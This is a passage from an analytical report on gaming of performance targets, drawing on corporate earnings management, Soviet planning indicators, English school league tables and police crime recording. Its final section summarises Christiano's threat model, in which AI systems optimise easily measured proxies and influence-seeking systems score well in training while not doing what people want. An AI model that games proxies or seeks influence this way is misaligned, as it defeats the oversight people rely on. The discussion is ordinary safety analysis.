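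These answers show that the motive is common, at least among the executives who replied, but not how often they act on it. Only about 10 percent of those approached took part, and people do not always do what they say they would. Graham and colleagues thought the true figures could be higher, since most people are reluctant to admit that they waste their shareholders' money.

The evidence that executives prefer real methods to accounting methods is weaker. The survey took place in 2003, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, when executives probably found it easier to admit delaying a repair than doctoring a reserve. In a 1990 survey that Graham and colleagues cite, managers already considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting procedures. Nobody had asked executives the same questions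 before the scandals, so the 2003 answers cannot show that their methods had changed.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal went further in *Value destruction and financial reporting decisions*, claiming that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds had. To establish that, they would need to know which projects companies had dropped and what those projects would have earned, and they couldn't learn either from a questionnaire about what respondents would be willing to do.

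Estimates of how many companies manage earnings also depend on what respondents count as earnings management. Several executives interviewed for the first survey thought every company does this, by which they meant running the business to keep profits smooth. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a later survey of 169 finance chiefs, put the share at about 20 percent.

### Accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

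Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to the scandals. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts, and they might have to return incentive pay if the accounts seriously broke the rules. The Act also required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. In the terms used here, it mainly improved verification, and quarterly earnings remained the target.

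Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for changes in the accounts of 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005. Outsiders cannot see whether a manager shaded an estimate, so the researchers calculated what each company's accruals would normally be and treated the rest as a sign of management. For each industry and year, they fitted the equation

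accruals / assets = k₁ (1 / assets) + k₂ (change in revenue / assets) + k₃ (plant and equipment / assets) + error.

Accruals here are earnings minus cash from operations, and assets are the previous year's. When the researchers used the fitted equation to predict a company's normal accruals, they subtracted growth in unpaid customer bills from the change in revenue, because managers can inflate revenue by booking doubtful credit sales. Normal accruals are usually negative, because machines' loss of value reduces earnings without any cash leaving the company. Suppose a company with $100 million of assets has accruals of −$2 million, and the equation predicts −$5 million. The difference of $3 million, or 3 percent of assets, counts as *discretionary*.

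They looked for real earnings management in a similar way. The signs were production costs too high for a company's sales, unusual cash flow, and too little spending on research, advertising and administration.

Discretionary accruals grew from 1987 and were especially high in 2000 and 2001. They fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, with most of the fall in accruals that had raised profits. Meanwhile, production costs became abnormally high and discretionary spending abnormally low. Companies that had only just reached a benchmark, for instance by meeting analysts' consensus forecast or beating it by no more than a cent per share, relied less on accruals and more on changes to their operations than similar companies had before 2002. Cohen and colleagues suggested that companies had switched to methods that cost shareholders more but were harder to detect.

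Some of their other results fit this account less well. In their fuller analysis, real earnings management was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before the Act. Companies that had only just reached a benchmark showed less of it than other companies, both before and after the Act, which would be surprising if they had used it to reach the benchmark. Abnormal cash flow also rose after the Act, but this is hard to interpret, because cutting research saves cash in the short run while overproduction uses it.

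The method compares each company with others in the same industry and year, so if a whole industry cut research to protect its profits, the cut would look largely normal. A company that cut research because its ideas were worse than its rivals' would look as if it were gaming.

Cohen and colleagues did not claim that the Act alone had caused the changes. Investors, auditors and regulators had become more vigilant after the scandals. Incentives had changed too, since stock options made up as much as 45 percent of chief executives' pay by 2001. Once they accounted for how executives were paid, accrual management in 2000 and 2001 no longer stood out from its earlier trend. They also could not tell whether total earnings management had gone up or down.

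Later studies have made the switch look less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate the findings and extended the analysis beyond 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some choices in study design, and companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, contradicts the original study on real earnings management.

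| Study | Accrual management after the Act | Real earnings management after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 1987 to 2005 | Fell | Rose |
| Pincus and colleagues, re-examination | Fall depends partly on study design | Rise depends partly on study design |
| *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, 1996 to 2018 | Fell at first, then returned to its earlier level | Fell and remained lower |

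The studies provide reasonable evidence that accrual management fell in the first few years, but much weaker evidence of displacement. The measures are so indirect that a different starting year or set of controls may reverse the result. If the study that runs to 2018 is right, stricter verification did not lead managers to cut research, but its effect on the accounts wore off. Most of the natural experiments on falsification followed their reforms for only a few years, so they would have missed an effect that faded this slowly.

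The direction matters because the two kinds of earnings management do different amounts of damage. Suppose companies inflate their profits by $10 million, $8 million of it with accruals and $2 million by cutting useful spending. If, to use invented costs, each dollar raised with accruals costs shareholders 5 cents and each dollar raised by cuts costs them 30 cents, the total cost is $1 million. If a reform then reduced the amount raised with accruals to $2 million but the amount raised by cuts grew to $4 million, gaming would fall to $6 million while its cost rose to $1.3 million. Even if companies did switch, nobody has measured the real costs well enough to say whether the Act had such an effect.

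### More frequent reports and long-term investment

A company that reports more often gives investors more information, but each report covers less of what an investment will eventually earn. Suppose a new product loses $4 million in its first quarter and $1 million in its second, then earns $2 million and $6 million in the next two. An annual report includes a gain of $3 million. Half-yearly reports include a loss of $5 million followed by a gain of $8 million, and a company that reports quarterly has to explain two losses in a row before the product makes a profit.

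This need not matter if investors can tell a slow project from a bad one. If they can't, and managers care about the share price in the meantime, the managers have a reason to avoid the project. Investors may expect this and mark the shares down. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) describes economic models in which managers still underinvest, because any one manager who invested more would see the company's earnings fall and get no credit for the investment.

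Frequent reports could also encourage good investment. Lenders and shareholders who know more about a company may charge less for capital and can stop managers from spending it on unprofitable expansion. Economic theory therefore does not settle whether more frequent reporting helps or harms.

Kraft and colleagues studied the period from 1950 to 1970, when American companies began reporting more often, though not all at the same time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had required annual reports since 1934, and it required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had asked its companies for quarterly reports in 1929, but the American Stock Exchange began to press for them only in 1962. When a new rule made some companies report more often, those whose reporting did not change could serve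 as a comparison group.

Relative to the comparison group, companies that had to report more often saw investment in fixed assets, such as factories and machinery, fall by an amount equal to about 1.5 to 1.9 percent of their total assets. The decline lasted at least five years. Investment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change, and the estimate held up when the researchers controlled for events that affected a particular industry or state in a particular year.

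Sales per dollar of assets and the return on assets fell along with investment. Both should have risen if companies had only stopped building factories they didn't need, because they would have produced as much as before with fewer assets. Sales growth also slowed, but this is weaker evidence, because cutting wasteful expansion could slow it too. The fall in investment was concentrated in industries where new plant takes longer to pay off, and the researchers found no similar fall in assets that pay off sooner, such as inventory. These findings suggest that short-termism explains much of the fall in investment.

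However, this evidence comes from companies more than fifty years ago, when investors had far fewer other sources of information. Kraft and colleagues also lacked the data to study research spending, which matters more to many companies today than machinery does.

From 2007, a European directive led Britain to require listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly reports. Kraft and colleagues cite an apparently conflicting 2016 study by Nallareddy and others, which found no resulting fall in overall investment. That result is weak evidence about American-style reporting, because 94 percent of the British companies that had to start publishing these statements only described their business. They gave no quarterly sales or earnings, so analysts had no reported quarterly profit to forecast.

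Another study they cite, by Ernstberger and others, found that the European requirement led to more real earnings management around quarterly benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because a company that moves an advertising campaign from March to April raises earnings in one quarter and lowers them in the next without investing less over the year.

Neither finding shows what happens when quarterly reports become optional again, as they did in Britain in 2014. Removing the requirement may not undo its effect, because investors used to quarterly news may take silence as a bad sign, and a company that expects this will continue to publish.

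In a laboratory, researchers set the reporting frequency themselves, so it cannot coincide with a change in companies' prospects. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, participants made managers' investment decisions under different reporting frequencies. Frequent reporting made them somewhat more short-sighted. It also did not provide the main benefit its supporters would expect, a reduction in the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent.

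Letting the managers announce non-binding investment plans reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. A company might therefore do better to explain its investment plans than to report its profits more often, although a laboratory result is weak evidence for a national policy.

The experiment found an effect in the same direction as the historical study did. It can't confirm the size of that effect, because laboratory participants don't face dismissal or a hostile takeover after a bad quarter. Real managers might react more strongly, or they might know more ways to persuade investors to wait.

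### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

The SEC proposed on 5 May 2026 to let companies replace their three quarterly reports a year with one half-yearly report. Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that a company would choose this option by ticking a box on its annual report and could not change its choice until the next one. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly report, including accounts reviewed by an auditor. Companies that did nothing would continue to report quarterly.

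President Trump had called for the change in September 2025, arguing that it would help managers focus on the long term. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has put more emphasis on flexibility and on encouraging companies to go public and stay public. American exchanges list about 4,700 companies today, down from about 7,800 in 1997, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Mondaq's *Optional Semi-Annual Reporting For All Canadian Public Companies* (2026) describes the United States and Canada as outliers, since the European Union dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2013 and Japan did so in 2024.

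The SEC had asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018 but had taken no further action. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, investors generally wanted to keep quarterly reports. Many companies favoured half-yearly ones but accepted that investors value quarterly figures.

The response in 2026 was far more hostile. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, tracked the comment letters and found that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the proposal as of 8 August. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from the campaign Keep It Quarterly, puts the total above 200,000 and claims that Atkins attributed the letters to a misunderstanding of the proposal. The number of letters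 shows that opponents were well organised and that many people cared, but it is not evidence about how companies would invest.

Three professional bodies warned that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. They were the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts. Large investors can often talk to a company's managers directly, while small investors have to wait for the next report. A group of Wharton professors also argued, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated the harms.

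The historical evidence partly supports the SEC on long-term investment, but making half-yearly reporting optional may do little to relieve the pressure to meet quarterly forecasts. Cohen, Downes and colleagues expect many companies that choose half-yearly reports to keep announcing results every quarter, at least at first, partly to stay in touch with investors and partly because many need quarterly figures anyway for their lenders or regulators. If the announcements still include earnings per share, analysts can still forecast that number and managers will still want to meet the forecast. But investors would lose the auditor-reviewed accounts that now accompany the number, so it would be less well verified.

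Smaller companies are more likely to stop quarterly announcements altogether, and many could also avoid having an auditor vouch for their internal controls. A separate SEC proposal would generally require this only of companies that have at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and have been filing reports for at least five years. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* cites the SEC's estimate that about 81 percent of reporting companies would be exempt from the fullest requirements, though these companies account for only about 6.5 percent of the market value of publicly held shares.

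Both plans were still proposals in late November 2026, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027. If the SEC adopts them together, researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of fewer reports from those of weaker auditing. They could compare established companies just above and just below $2 billion. Both groups would have the same choice about how often to report, but only the larger companies would need the auditor's check. If stricter verification after 2002 pushed managers from using accruals to cutting useful spending, managers at companies that escape the check should start to shift back to accruals.

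## Case histories of targets revised again and again

Researchers rarely follow a repaired measure for more than a few years, but governments often keep a target for decades and repair it many times, as American officials did with the job-training measures and the Medicare payment formula. This gives people time to find a way around each repair and officials time to respond. The Soviet Union has the longest record, because its planners set production targets for factories for about sixty years.

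### Soviet factories from tonnes to net output

Planners in Moscow could not watch every factory, so they set each one targets for a few quantities and paid its managers a bonus for meeting them. In *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), the British economist Alec Nove argued that whichever quantity the planners chose, managers could meet the target in ways that wasted something else. Chandelier factories, like the nail factory Campbell described, had targets in tonnes, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that they made the heaviest chandeliers they could.

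The American economist Joseph Berliner described Soviet managers' incentives in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), drawing on interviews with people who had left the country. A manager who reached 100 percent of the plan earned a large bonus, while one who reached 99 percent generally earned none. If a factory beat its plan by a wide margin, the planners raised its plan for the following year. Managers therefore hid how much they could produce, asked for more labour and materials than they needed, and tried to finish only slightly above 100 percent. This motive came from the way planners set the level of the target, so a better indicator would not have removed it.

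For factories that made many different things, the main indicator was gross output, the rouble value of everything they produced, including the materials. Suppose a clothing factory adds 20 roubles of work to every coat and can use cloth costing either 30 or 80 roubles per coat. Each coat then counts as 50 or 100 roubles. To fulfil a plan of 1 million roubles, the factory has to make 20,000 coats from the cheap cloth but only 10,000 from the expensive cloth, so it will choose the expensive cloth and make half as many coats.

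In September 1965, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin announced a reform meant to stop factories from gaming their output targets. Izvestiia's *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965) sets out the plan to judge factories less by gross output and more by sales, profitability and quality. A Soviet account in *Liberman Reforms* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History) explains that a sales target would give purchasers economic control over production. Coats that nobody bought would no longer count toward a factory's target.

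But purchasers could rarely refuse, because goods were scarce and the state often assigned a factory or shop its supplier, so the 100-rouble coat also sold. A sales target in roubles still rewarded expensive materials. The profit target gave managers another reason to drop cheap products, or to alter a product slightly and have officials approve a higher price for it as a new one. Growth sped up in the late 1960s, but ministries soon took back much of the freedom the reform had given managers, so it is hard to say what the new indicators achieved.

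According to a declassified CIA paper, the reported rouble value of Soviet industrial output grew by 5.7 percent in 1977, just above the planned 5.6 percent, and all but two of the industrial ministries fulfilled their plans. Yet for more than two-thirds of the individual products with published figures, the quantity produced fell short of the plan. A shift towards expensive goods and disguised price rises would produce this pattern. But the published figures covered only part of industry, so better results elsewhere could explain some of the gap.

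A decree of July 1979 introduced *normative net output*. Planners gave each product a standard value that covered wages and profit but not materials. The coat now counted as 20 roubles whatever cloth the factory used, which dealt with a trick that people had complained about for a generation. But factories now had a reason to argue for higher standard values. A factory that persuaded officials to value a coat at 25 roubles could meet a plan of 400,000 roubles with 16,000 coats instead of 20,000. Factories could also favour products that needed a lot of labour, and they gained nothing on this indicator by saving cloth. The state had to set these values for an enormous number of products and relied on the factories for much of the information, as Medicare later relied on insurers for diagnoses.

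By 1984, the government was trying out another scheme in five ministries, which gave more weight to whether factories delivered what their customers had ordered. Hewett (1984) noted that new reforms now came every five or six years, roughly in step with the five-year plans. He quoted the economist Gertrude Schroeder's phrase, a "treadmill of reforms", and added that Western specialists were on it too. Hanson was still writing about the same problem in *Success indicators revisited* (1983), a quarter of a century after Nove's paper.

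The Soviet record is good evidence that replacing one narrow indicator with another does not end gaming. It is weaker evidence about whether using a broader set of indicators would. Planners did add targets for costs, quality and product mix, but these often conflicted, and managers put the ones that carried the bonus first. No one outside the hierarchy could reject a bad coat. Customers in a market economy have that power, and so do users of some public services, at least in principle. English parents can choose between schools, and the government tried to help them by publishing exam results.

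### English schools from five good grades to Progress 8

In 1992, the government began publishing results for every secondary school in England, and newspapers turned them into league tables. The headline figure was the share of pupils who earned a grade C or above in at least five GCSEs, the exams most pupils take at 16. Schools with poor results could lose pupils. Later governments also threatened to close these schools or replace their management.

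This gave schools a reason to favour borderline pupils, as the pass mark later did in Chicago. David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell studied two London schools in the 1990s and found that teachers concentrated extra help on pupils near the C/D border.

Schools could also change what pupils studied. To give vocational courses equal status, officials counted some of them as equivalent to several GCSEs. One popular information technology course was worth four, so a pupil who passed it needed only one other good grade to count as a success. According to government figures, pupils up to 16 took about 15,000 of these equivalent qualifications in 2004 and 575,000 in 2010. Alison Wolf concluded in her official 2011 review of vocational education that the tables had encouraged schools to enter pupils for qualifications that did little for their prospects. Many pupils may still have enjoyed the courses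 and learned something from them.

The government first changed the headline figure in 2006, requiring the five good grades to include English and mathematics. This showed how much of the earlier success had come from other subjects. In 2011, about 80 percent of pupils gained five good grades of any kind, but only about 59 percent did so with English and mathematics included. From 2014, no qualification counted as more than one GCSE, and the government removed most of the vocational courses from the tables.

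Meanwhile, officials had been trying to fix the tables' other weakness, that schools with able pupils looked good however well they taught. *Value-added* measures, published from 2002, compared pupils' GCSE results with those of others who had done equally well in earlier tests. A later version also adjusted for poverty, ethnicity and other circumstances. Ministers dropped it in 2011, arguing that it was hard to understand and implied lower expectations for poor children. Neither version did much to discourage gaming while in use, because officials still used the share of pupils with five good grades to decide which schools were in trouble, and equivalent qualifications also raised the value-added score.

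The league tables may nonetheless have improved teaching. Wales stopped publishing its tables in 2001, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared similar schools in the two countries and estimated that the change lowered Welsh pupils' results by almost two GCSE grades each, added up over all their subjects. However, they measured exam results, and English schools had more reason than Welsh ones to choose qualifications for the league-table points they earned. Some of the estimated difference may therefore reflect gaming in England rather than better teaching.

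Progress 8, introduced in 2016, combined several of these fixes. It measures pupils' results in eight subjects against those of pupils nationally who had similar results at the end of primary school. English and mathematics count double. According to Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform*, three more places go to academic subjects such as sciences, languages and humanities, and the last three are open. Grades are now numbers instead of letters, and every grade counts, so a school gains as much from moving a pupil from a 2 to a 3 as from a 4 to a 5. In principle, this removed the incentive to neglect the weakest pupils.

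Schools soon began filling one of the open places with the European Computer Driving Licence, a qualification in basic office software. It took far less teaching time than a GCSE, and some schools taught it in a few days. Pupils also tended to score much better in it than in their other subjects. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, and the government then stopped counting it. The distortion was smaller than with courses worth four GCSEs, because it affected one place in eight and officials reacted within a couple of years.

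The score still depended on which pupils were counted. A school's results include the pupils on its roll in January of their exam year. Suppose five pupils in a year group of 100 stop attending and take no exams. If similar pupils elsewhere average a grade 5, each of the five scores −5. If everyone else makes average progress, the school's score falls from 0 to −0.25, equivalent to every pupil doing a quarter of a grade worse in every subject. If the school removed the five from its roll before January, its score would return to 0.

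*Off-rolling* means removing a pupil without a formal exclusion, mainly for the school's benefit. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, found that more than 19,000 pupils who were a year from their exams in January 2016 had left their school by the following January. About half did not reappear in another state school. Some families move abroad or choose to teach a child at home, so these figures don't measure how many pupils were off-rolled. Progress 8 did not create the problem, because raw pass rates had also rewarded off-rolling. From 2018, the government limited how far one pupil's score could fall, which reduced the benefit to schools, and in 2019 Ofsted began to look for off-rolling in inspections. Analysts at FFT Education Datalab, a research group, proposed a more thorough remedy, making each school responsible for a pupil's results in proportion to the time the pupil had spent there.

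### The next version of Progress 8

England has no Progress 8 scores for 2025 or 2026 because the pandemic cancelled the primary school tests that those pupils would have taken, according to the Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025). The department's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026) proposes a new model, which Schools Week expects to apply first to exams in 2029. An official curriculum review led by Becky Francis had recommended keeping the existing structure, according to Tes.

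| Places in the score | Current model | Proposed model |
|---|---|---|
| English and mathematics | 2, counted double | 2, counted double |
| Academic or science places | 3 for sciences, languages or humanities | 2 for science, including computer science |
| Breadth | None | 2, from different groups among humanities, creative subjects and languages |
| Free choice | 3 | 2 |

No more than two technical awards, the approved vocational courses, could count in the last four places. The change is partly a response to a failed target, the share of pupils entered for the *English Baccalaureate*, which the government had also published since 2010. The English Baccalaureate is a set of academic subjects that excluded the arts. The department now accepts that the measure restricted pupils' choices, and that more entries for these subjects at 16 did not lead more pupils to study them afterwards. Nobody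 ranked secondary schools on what their pupils studied later, so those later choices could be used to check whether the target had worked, though the department took about fifteen years to reach its conclusion.

ASCL, the association of school leaders, objects in *Key Stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026) that the new categories leave pupils too little choice and favour some subjects in which teachers are scarce. A school that cannot hire a good language teacher might serve its pupils worse by following the measure. As a formula becomes broader, its designers decide more of a school's timetable.

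A smaller proposal would make the published ratings less precise. The department now calls a school "average" unless its score differs from the national average by more than chance would explain. Under the proposal, it would rank schools and divide them by percentile, perhaps into fifths. These groups would be easier to understand and would separate schools more sharply, but small schools have noisier scores, so luck would more often put them in the top or bottom group. The department intends to show three years of scores and the number of pupils alongside the rating, which helps readers who read more than the rating itself.

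### Recorded crime in England and Wales

Police forces record the crime figures used to judge them. A force under pressure to cut burglary can lower its figure by preventing burglaries or by deciding that some reported burglaries do not amount to crimes. In 2002, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, adopted a national standard under which officers should record a reported crime unless credible evidence contradicts the report. Until about 2007, the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked whether forces followed the standard.

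The Crime Survey for England and Wales provided a measure of crime that had no target attached. It asks a sample of households about their experience of crime, whether or not they told the police. In 2013, the Office for National Statistics compared the survey with police records for the offences both covered. The two had moved broadly together while police records were being audited, but between 2006–07 and 2011–12 recorded crime fell by about 33 percent and surveyed crime by only 17 percent. A serving officer, James Patrick, then told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were downgrading or discouraging reports, and the committee blamed numerical targets.

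The statistics regulator withdrew the accreditation of police crime figures as "National Statistics" in January 2014. They have had the lower status of official statistics ever since. Later that year, the police inspectorate estimated that forces were recording only 80.5 percent of the crimes reported to them and missing more than 800,000 a year.

Regular inspections followed, and HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate under its present name, reports a large improvement.

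| Inspections | All crime recorded | Violent crime recorded | Sexual offences recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The last gain is uncertain because in May 2023 the Home Office reduced the number of crimes officers must record when one victim reports several by the same offender. That change does not affect the earlier gains. Better recording also made crime appear to rise after 2014 while the survey showed a long-term fall, much as Chinese air seemed to get dirtier when officials lost control of the monitors.

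### Better audits or weaker targets?

Besides inspections, two other changes could each explain more honest recording, but they happened at different times. Theresa May abolished the remaining national police targets in 2010, when she was home secretary, and many forces later dropped their own. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2024) also describes how forces separated the staff who record crime from those who manage performance, an arrangement one force called a "sterile corridor".

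| Period | Regular outside audits | Pressure from targets | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003–07 | Yes | Strong national targets | Roughly in line with the survey |
| About 2007–10 | No | National targets, gradually fewer | Falls away from the survey |
| 2010–14 | No | No national targets, but many local ones | Still poor in 2014 |
| 2014–25 | Yes | Weaker | Improves steadily |

Recording was still poor when inspectors arrived in 2014, four years after national targets were abolished. It had been reasonably good before 2007, when targets were strong but auditors were checking. The timing therefore suggests that checking mattered more than removing targets, although local targets survived 2010, so the two effects cannot be cleanly separated. The nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation interviewed agreed that inspections had been instrumental in improving recording, and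 several had overhauled their systems after a poor inspection.

A little evidence also comes from later years. The Justice Gap's *‘Targets are back’* describes how Priti Patel, home secretary from 2019 to 2022, planned to rank police forces on six types of crime, which chief constables saw as a return to targets. Crime recording continued to improve under inspection. Patel's rankings may have put less pressure on forces than the targets of the 2000s did, so this does not prove that audits can keep recording accurate however strong the pressure.

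The inspections also led to some gaming. Inspectors lower a force's grade for failing to record crimes but not for recording too many. One force told the regulator that it started "recording everything" after a poor grade. HMICFRS found that 2.3 percent of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, and up to 5 percent in some forces. This over-recording is much smaller than the fall in missed crimes. At the 2.3 percent rate, about 120,000 of the roughly 5.3 million crimes recorded in the year to March 2025 would have been unnecessary, while the number wrongly left out had fallen from over 800,000 to about 285,000.

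A bigger gap remains in incidents that officers close as antisocial behaviour. Where the behaviour was aimed at a particular person, inspectors found that forces had recorded only 51.9 percent of the crimes, and half of the missing ones were harassment. Inspectors have no comparable series going back to 2014, so the gap could be displacement or an old weakness that nobody had fixed. Some of the under-recording came from confusion about the rules.

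Recording also got worse again at some forces. Sussex Police recorded 94.6 percent of crime in 2016 but 85.6 percent in the 2021–22 inspections, and the rate at Devon and Cornwall Police fell from 93.4 percent in 2017 to 84 percent. Inspectors visited each force only every three to five years, which left time for standards to slip between visits.

National targets are now returning. The Home Office's *Police Performance Framework*, published in January 2026, sets targets for forces to answer 90 percent of emergency calls within ten seconds and to reach 90 percent of the most urgent incidents within 15 minutes in towns or 20 minutes in rural areas. Recorded crime is again among the headline measures, and the government wants to halve knife crime. Mason (2026), in *Forces ranked in terms of performance for first time in new framework*, reported that forces received their first rankings in July.

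The framework is better designed than the targets of the 2000s. It recognises that recorded crime may rise for good reasons, such as victims trusting the police more, and officials will compare it with the survey. They will also watch hospital admissions for knife injuries, which a police force cannot lower by reclassifying a report. But the survey figures in the framework cover England and Wales as a whole, so officials cannot use them to detect cheating by a single force. As the pressure grows, the inspectorate has also made crime recording part of its general inspections and will consider a full audit only where it becomes concerned. England and Wales had the same combination of stronger targets and less auditing after 2007. If recorded knife crime falls much faster than hospital admissions, that will be an early warning of gaming.

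JUSTICE's *Policing White Paper*, a response from a law reform charity, points out that when Manchester's chief constable made arrests a priority, arrests rose by 52 percent but charges rose by only 30 percent. The charity suspects that officers were filling quotas. Charges per arrest therefore fell by about 14 percent, but the police also charged many more people. Whether that is a success depends on the quality of the extra cases, which the counts of arrests and charges don't measure.

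### Metric fixation

In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller argues from histories like these that people hold on to three beliefs even when the results are bad: that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing them makes institutions accountable, and that attaching rewards and penalties to them is the best way to motivate people. He calls these beliefs *metric fixation*.

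Muller also describes a *rule cascade*, in which officials add rules to stop each way of gaming a metric until the rules slow the organisation down. English school tables fit this description well, since they now need lists of approved qualifications, caps on technical awards and special rules for subjects that overlap. On this view, even if better measurement stops the gaming, teachers, doctors and police officers lose time complying with it.

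Muller thinks measurement can work, and one success he discusses is a programme in Michigan's intensive care units. Staff followed a short checklist and tracked infections from tubes placed in large veins, and infections fell by about two-thirds within eighteen months. The doctors and nurses already wanted to prevent these infections, and used the figures to see whether they were succeeding. Muller argues that metrics work when they serve the purposes of the people being measured and little money depends on them. In this report's terms, he would keep the measure and reduce incentive strength.

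Bevan and Hood, who had collected the evidence of gaming in English emergency departments, took a more qualified view of health service targets. They compared the system with Soviet planning and found the same opportunities for gaming. One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Suspiciously many response times were recorded as just under eight minutes, and some ambulance services had "corrected" their records. Services classed anywhere from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of their calls as life-threatening.

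Yet reported performance also improved dramatically, and very long waits for operations largely disappeared. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could say how much of this improvement was real, because the government had not systematically looked for gaming. They thought it depended on the managers involved. Some will report their own failures, and others will try honestly but keep quiet about theirs. A third group shares the goals of the service but will game a target given a reason and an opportunity, and a few will manipulate anything. They recommended independent checks and some unpredictability about what inspectors would measure, which would mainly affect the managers who cheat when they have the chance.

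Carol Propper and colleagues later tested the waiting-time targets by comparing England with Scotland, which did not punish hospital managers for long waits in the same way. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers looked for signs that English hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or that patients had left hospital in worse health, and found none. As with the four-hour emergency target, hospitals did game the targets, but gaming did not account for the whole improvement.

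### The trouble with collecting failures

Targets that cause scandals get written about more than targets that work tolerably well, because scandals lead to inquiries, newspaper stories and court cases. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt a target, 900 improve slightly and 100 cheat. A historian who collects the cases that led to an inquiry will find almost only cheating. The number of examples in a book such as Muller's therefore cannot show how often targets fail. Long histories have a similar bias, because Soviet planning is famous for going wrong and officials do not keep revising a measure that causes no trouble.

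In a 2016 meta-analysis, Ed Gerrish combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of performance management in public organisations. He found that performance management improved results slightly on average. The effect was two to three times as large where organisations followed recognised good practice in using the figures to manage. These findings are hard to reconcile with either the claim that targets usually do more harm than good or the hopes of most governments that introduce them.

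A small positive average could also hide a few disasters among many modest gains. Gerrish's estimates are only as reliable as the outcome measures in the studies he combined. If recorded burglaries fall because a police force has stopped writing some of them down, a study that uses those records will count as a success in the meta-analysis.

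## Scalable oversight in an economy run by AI systems

A school or an insurer can try only a few ways around a target each year, but a developer can have an AI system produce millions of answers and reinforce whatever scores well. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would therefore widen an old gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue those that are hard to measure.

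Christiano gave the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because the result is soon visible. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. No quick result shows whether that help succeeded, so the helper has to understand the question and cannot rely on trial and error. Christiano also contrasted reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime, and improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well.

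Christiano expected people to respond much as governments have, by noticing when a proxy fails, improving it and banning the worst abuses. He thought this would work for a while. But as the economy became more complex, repairing the proxies would become too hard for people and would need trial and error, guided by some other easily measured objective. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time.

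In a comment under the essay, Christiano described this as the case where "our only problem is specifying goals", which is outer misalignment. If AI systems deliver what people measure, an obvious remedy is for people to learn to measure what they want, using AI help where they cannot judge alone.

The remedy does not address AI systems that come to seek influence, the subject of the essay's second half. Such a system would score well in training because high scores bring influence, so even an excellent measure of its work might not distinguish it from a system that does what people want.

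### Objections to the story

Optimisation has produced absurd results before, and people have noticed. George Dantzig, a mathematician who invented a widely used optimisation method in the late 1940s, applied it to his own diet, and the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list of foods, the answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for an ordinary diet. Computers then spread through the economy, and people did not forget about the things computers could not calculate. This is reassuring where people can easily judge a result, as Dantzig could, but Christiano was worried about results that people can't judge.

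Several readers challenged Christiano's essay in the comments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected the measurement problem to be solved by default, because people could use better AI systems to improve their own reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was predicting a catastrophe or describing current events. If Christiano was describing current events, the record of schools, hospitals and companies is direct evidence about the problem.

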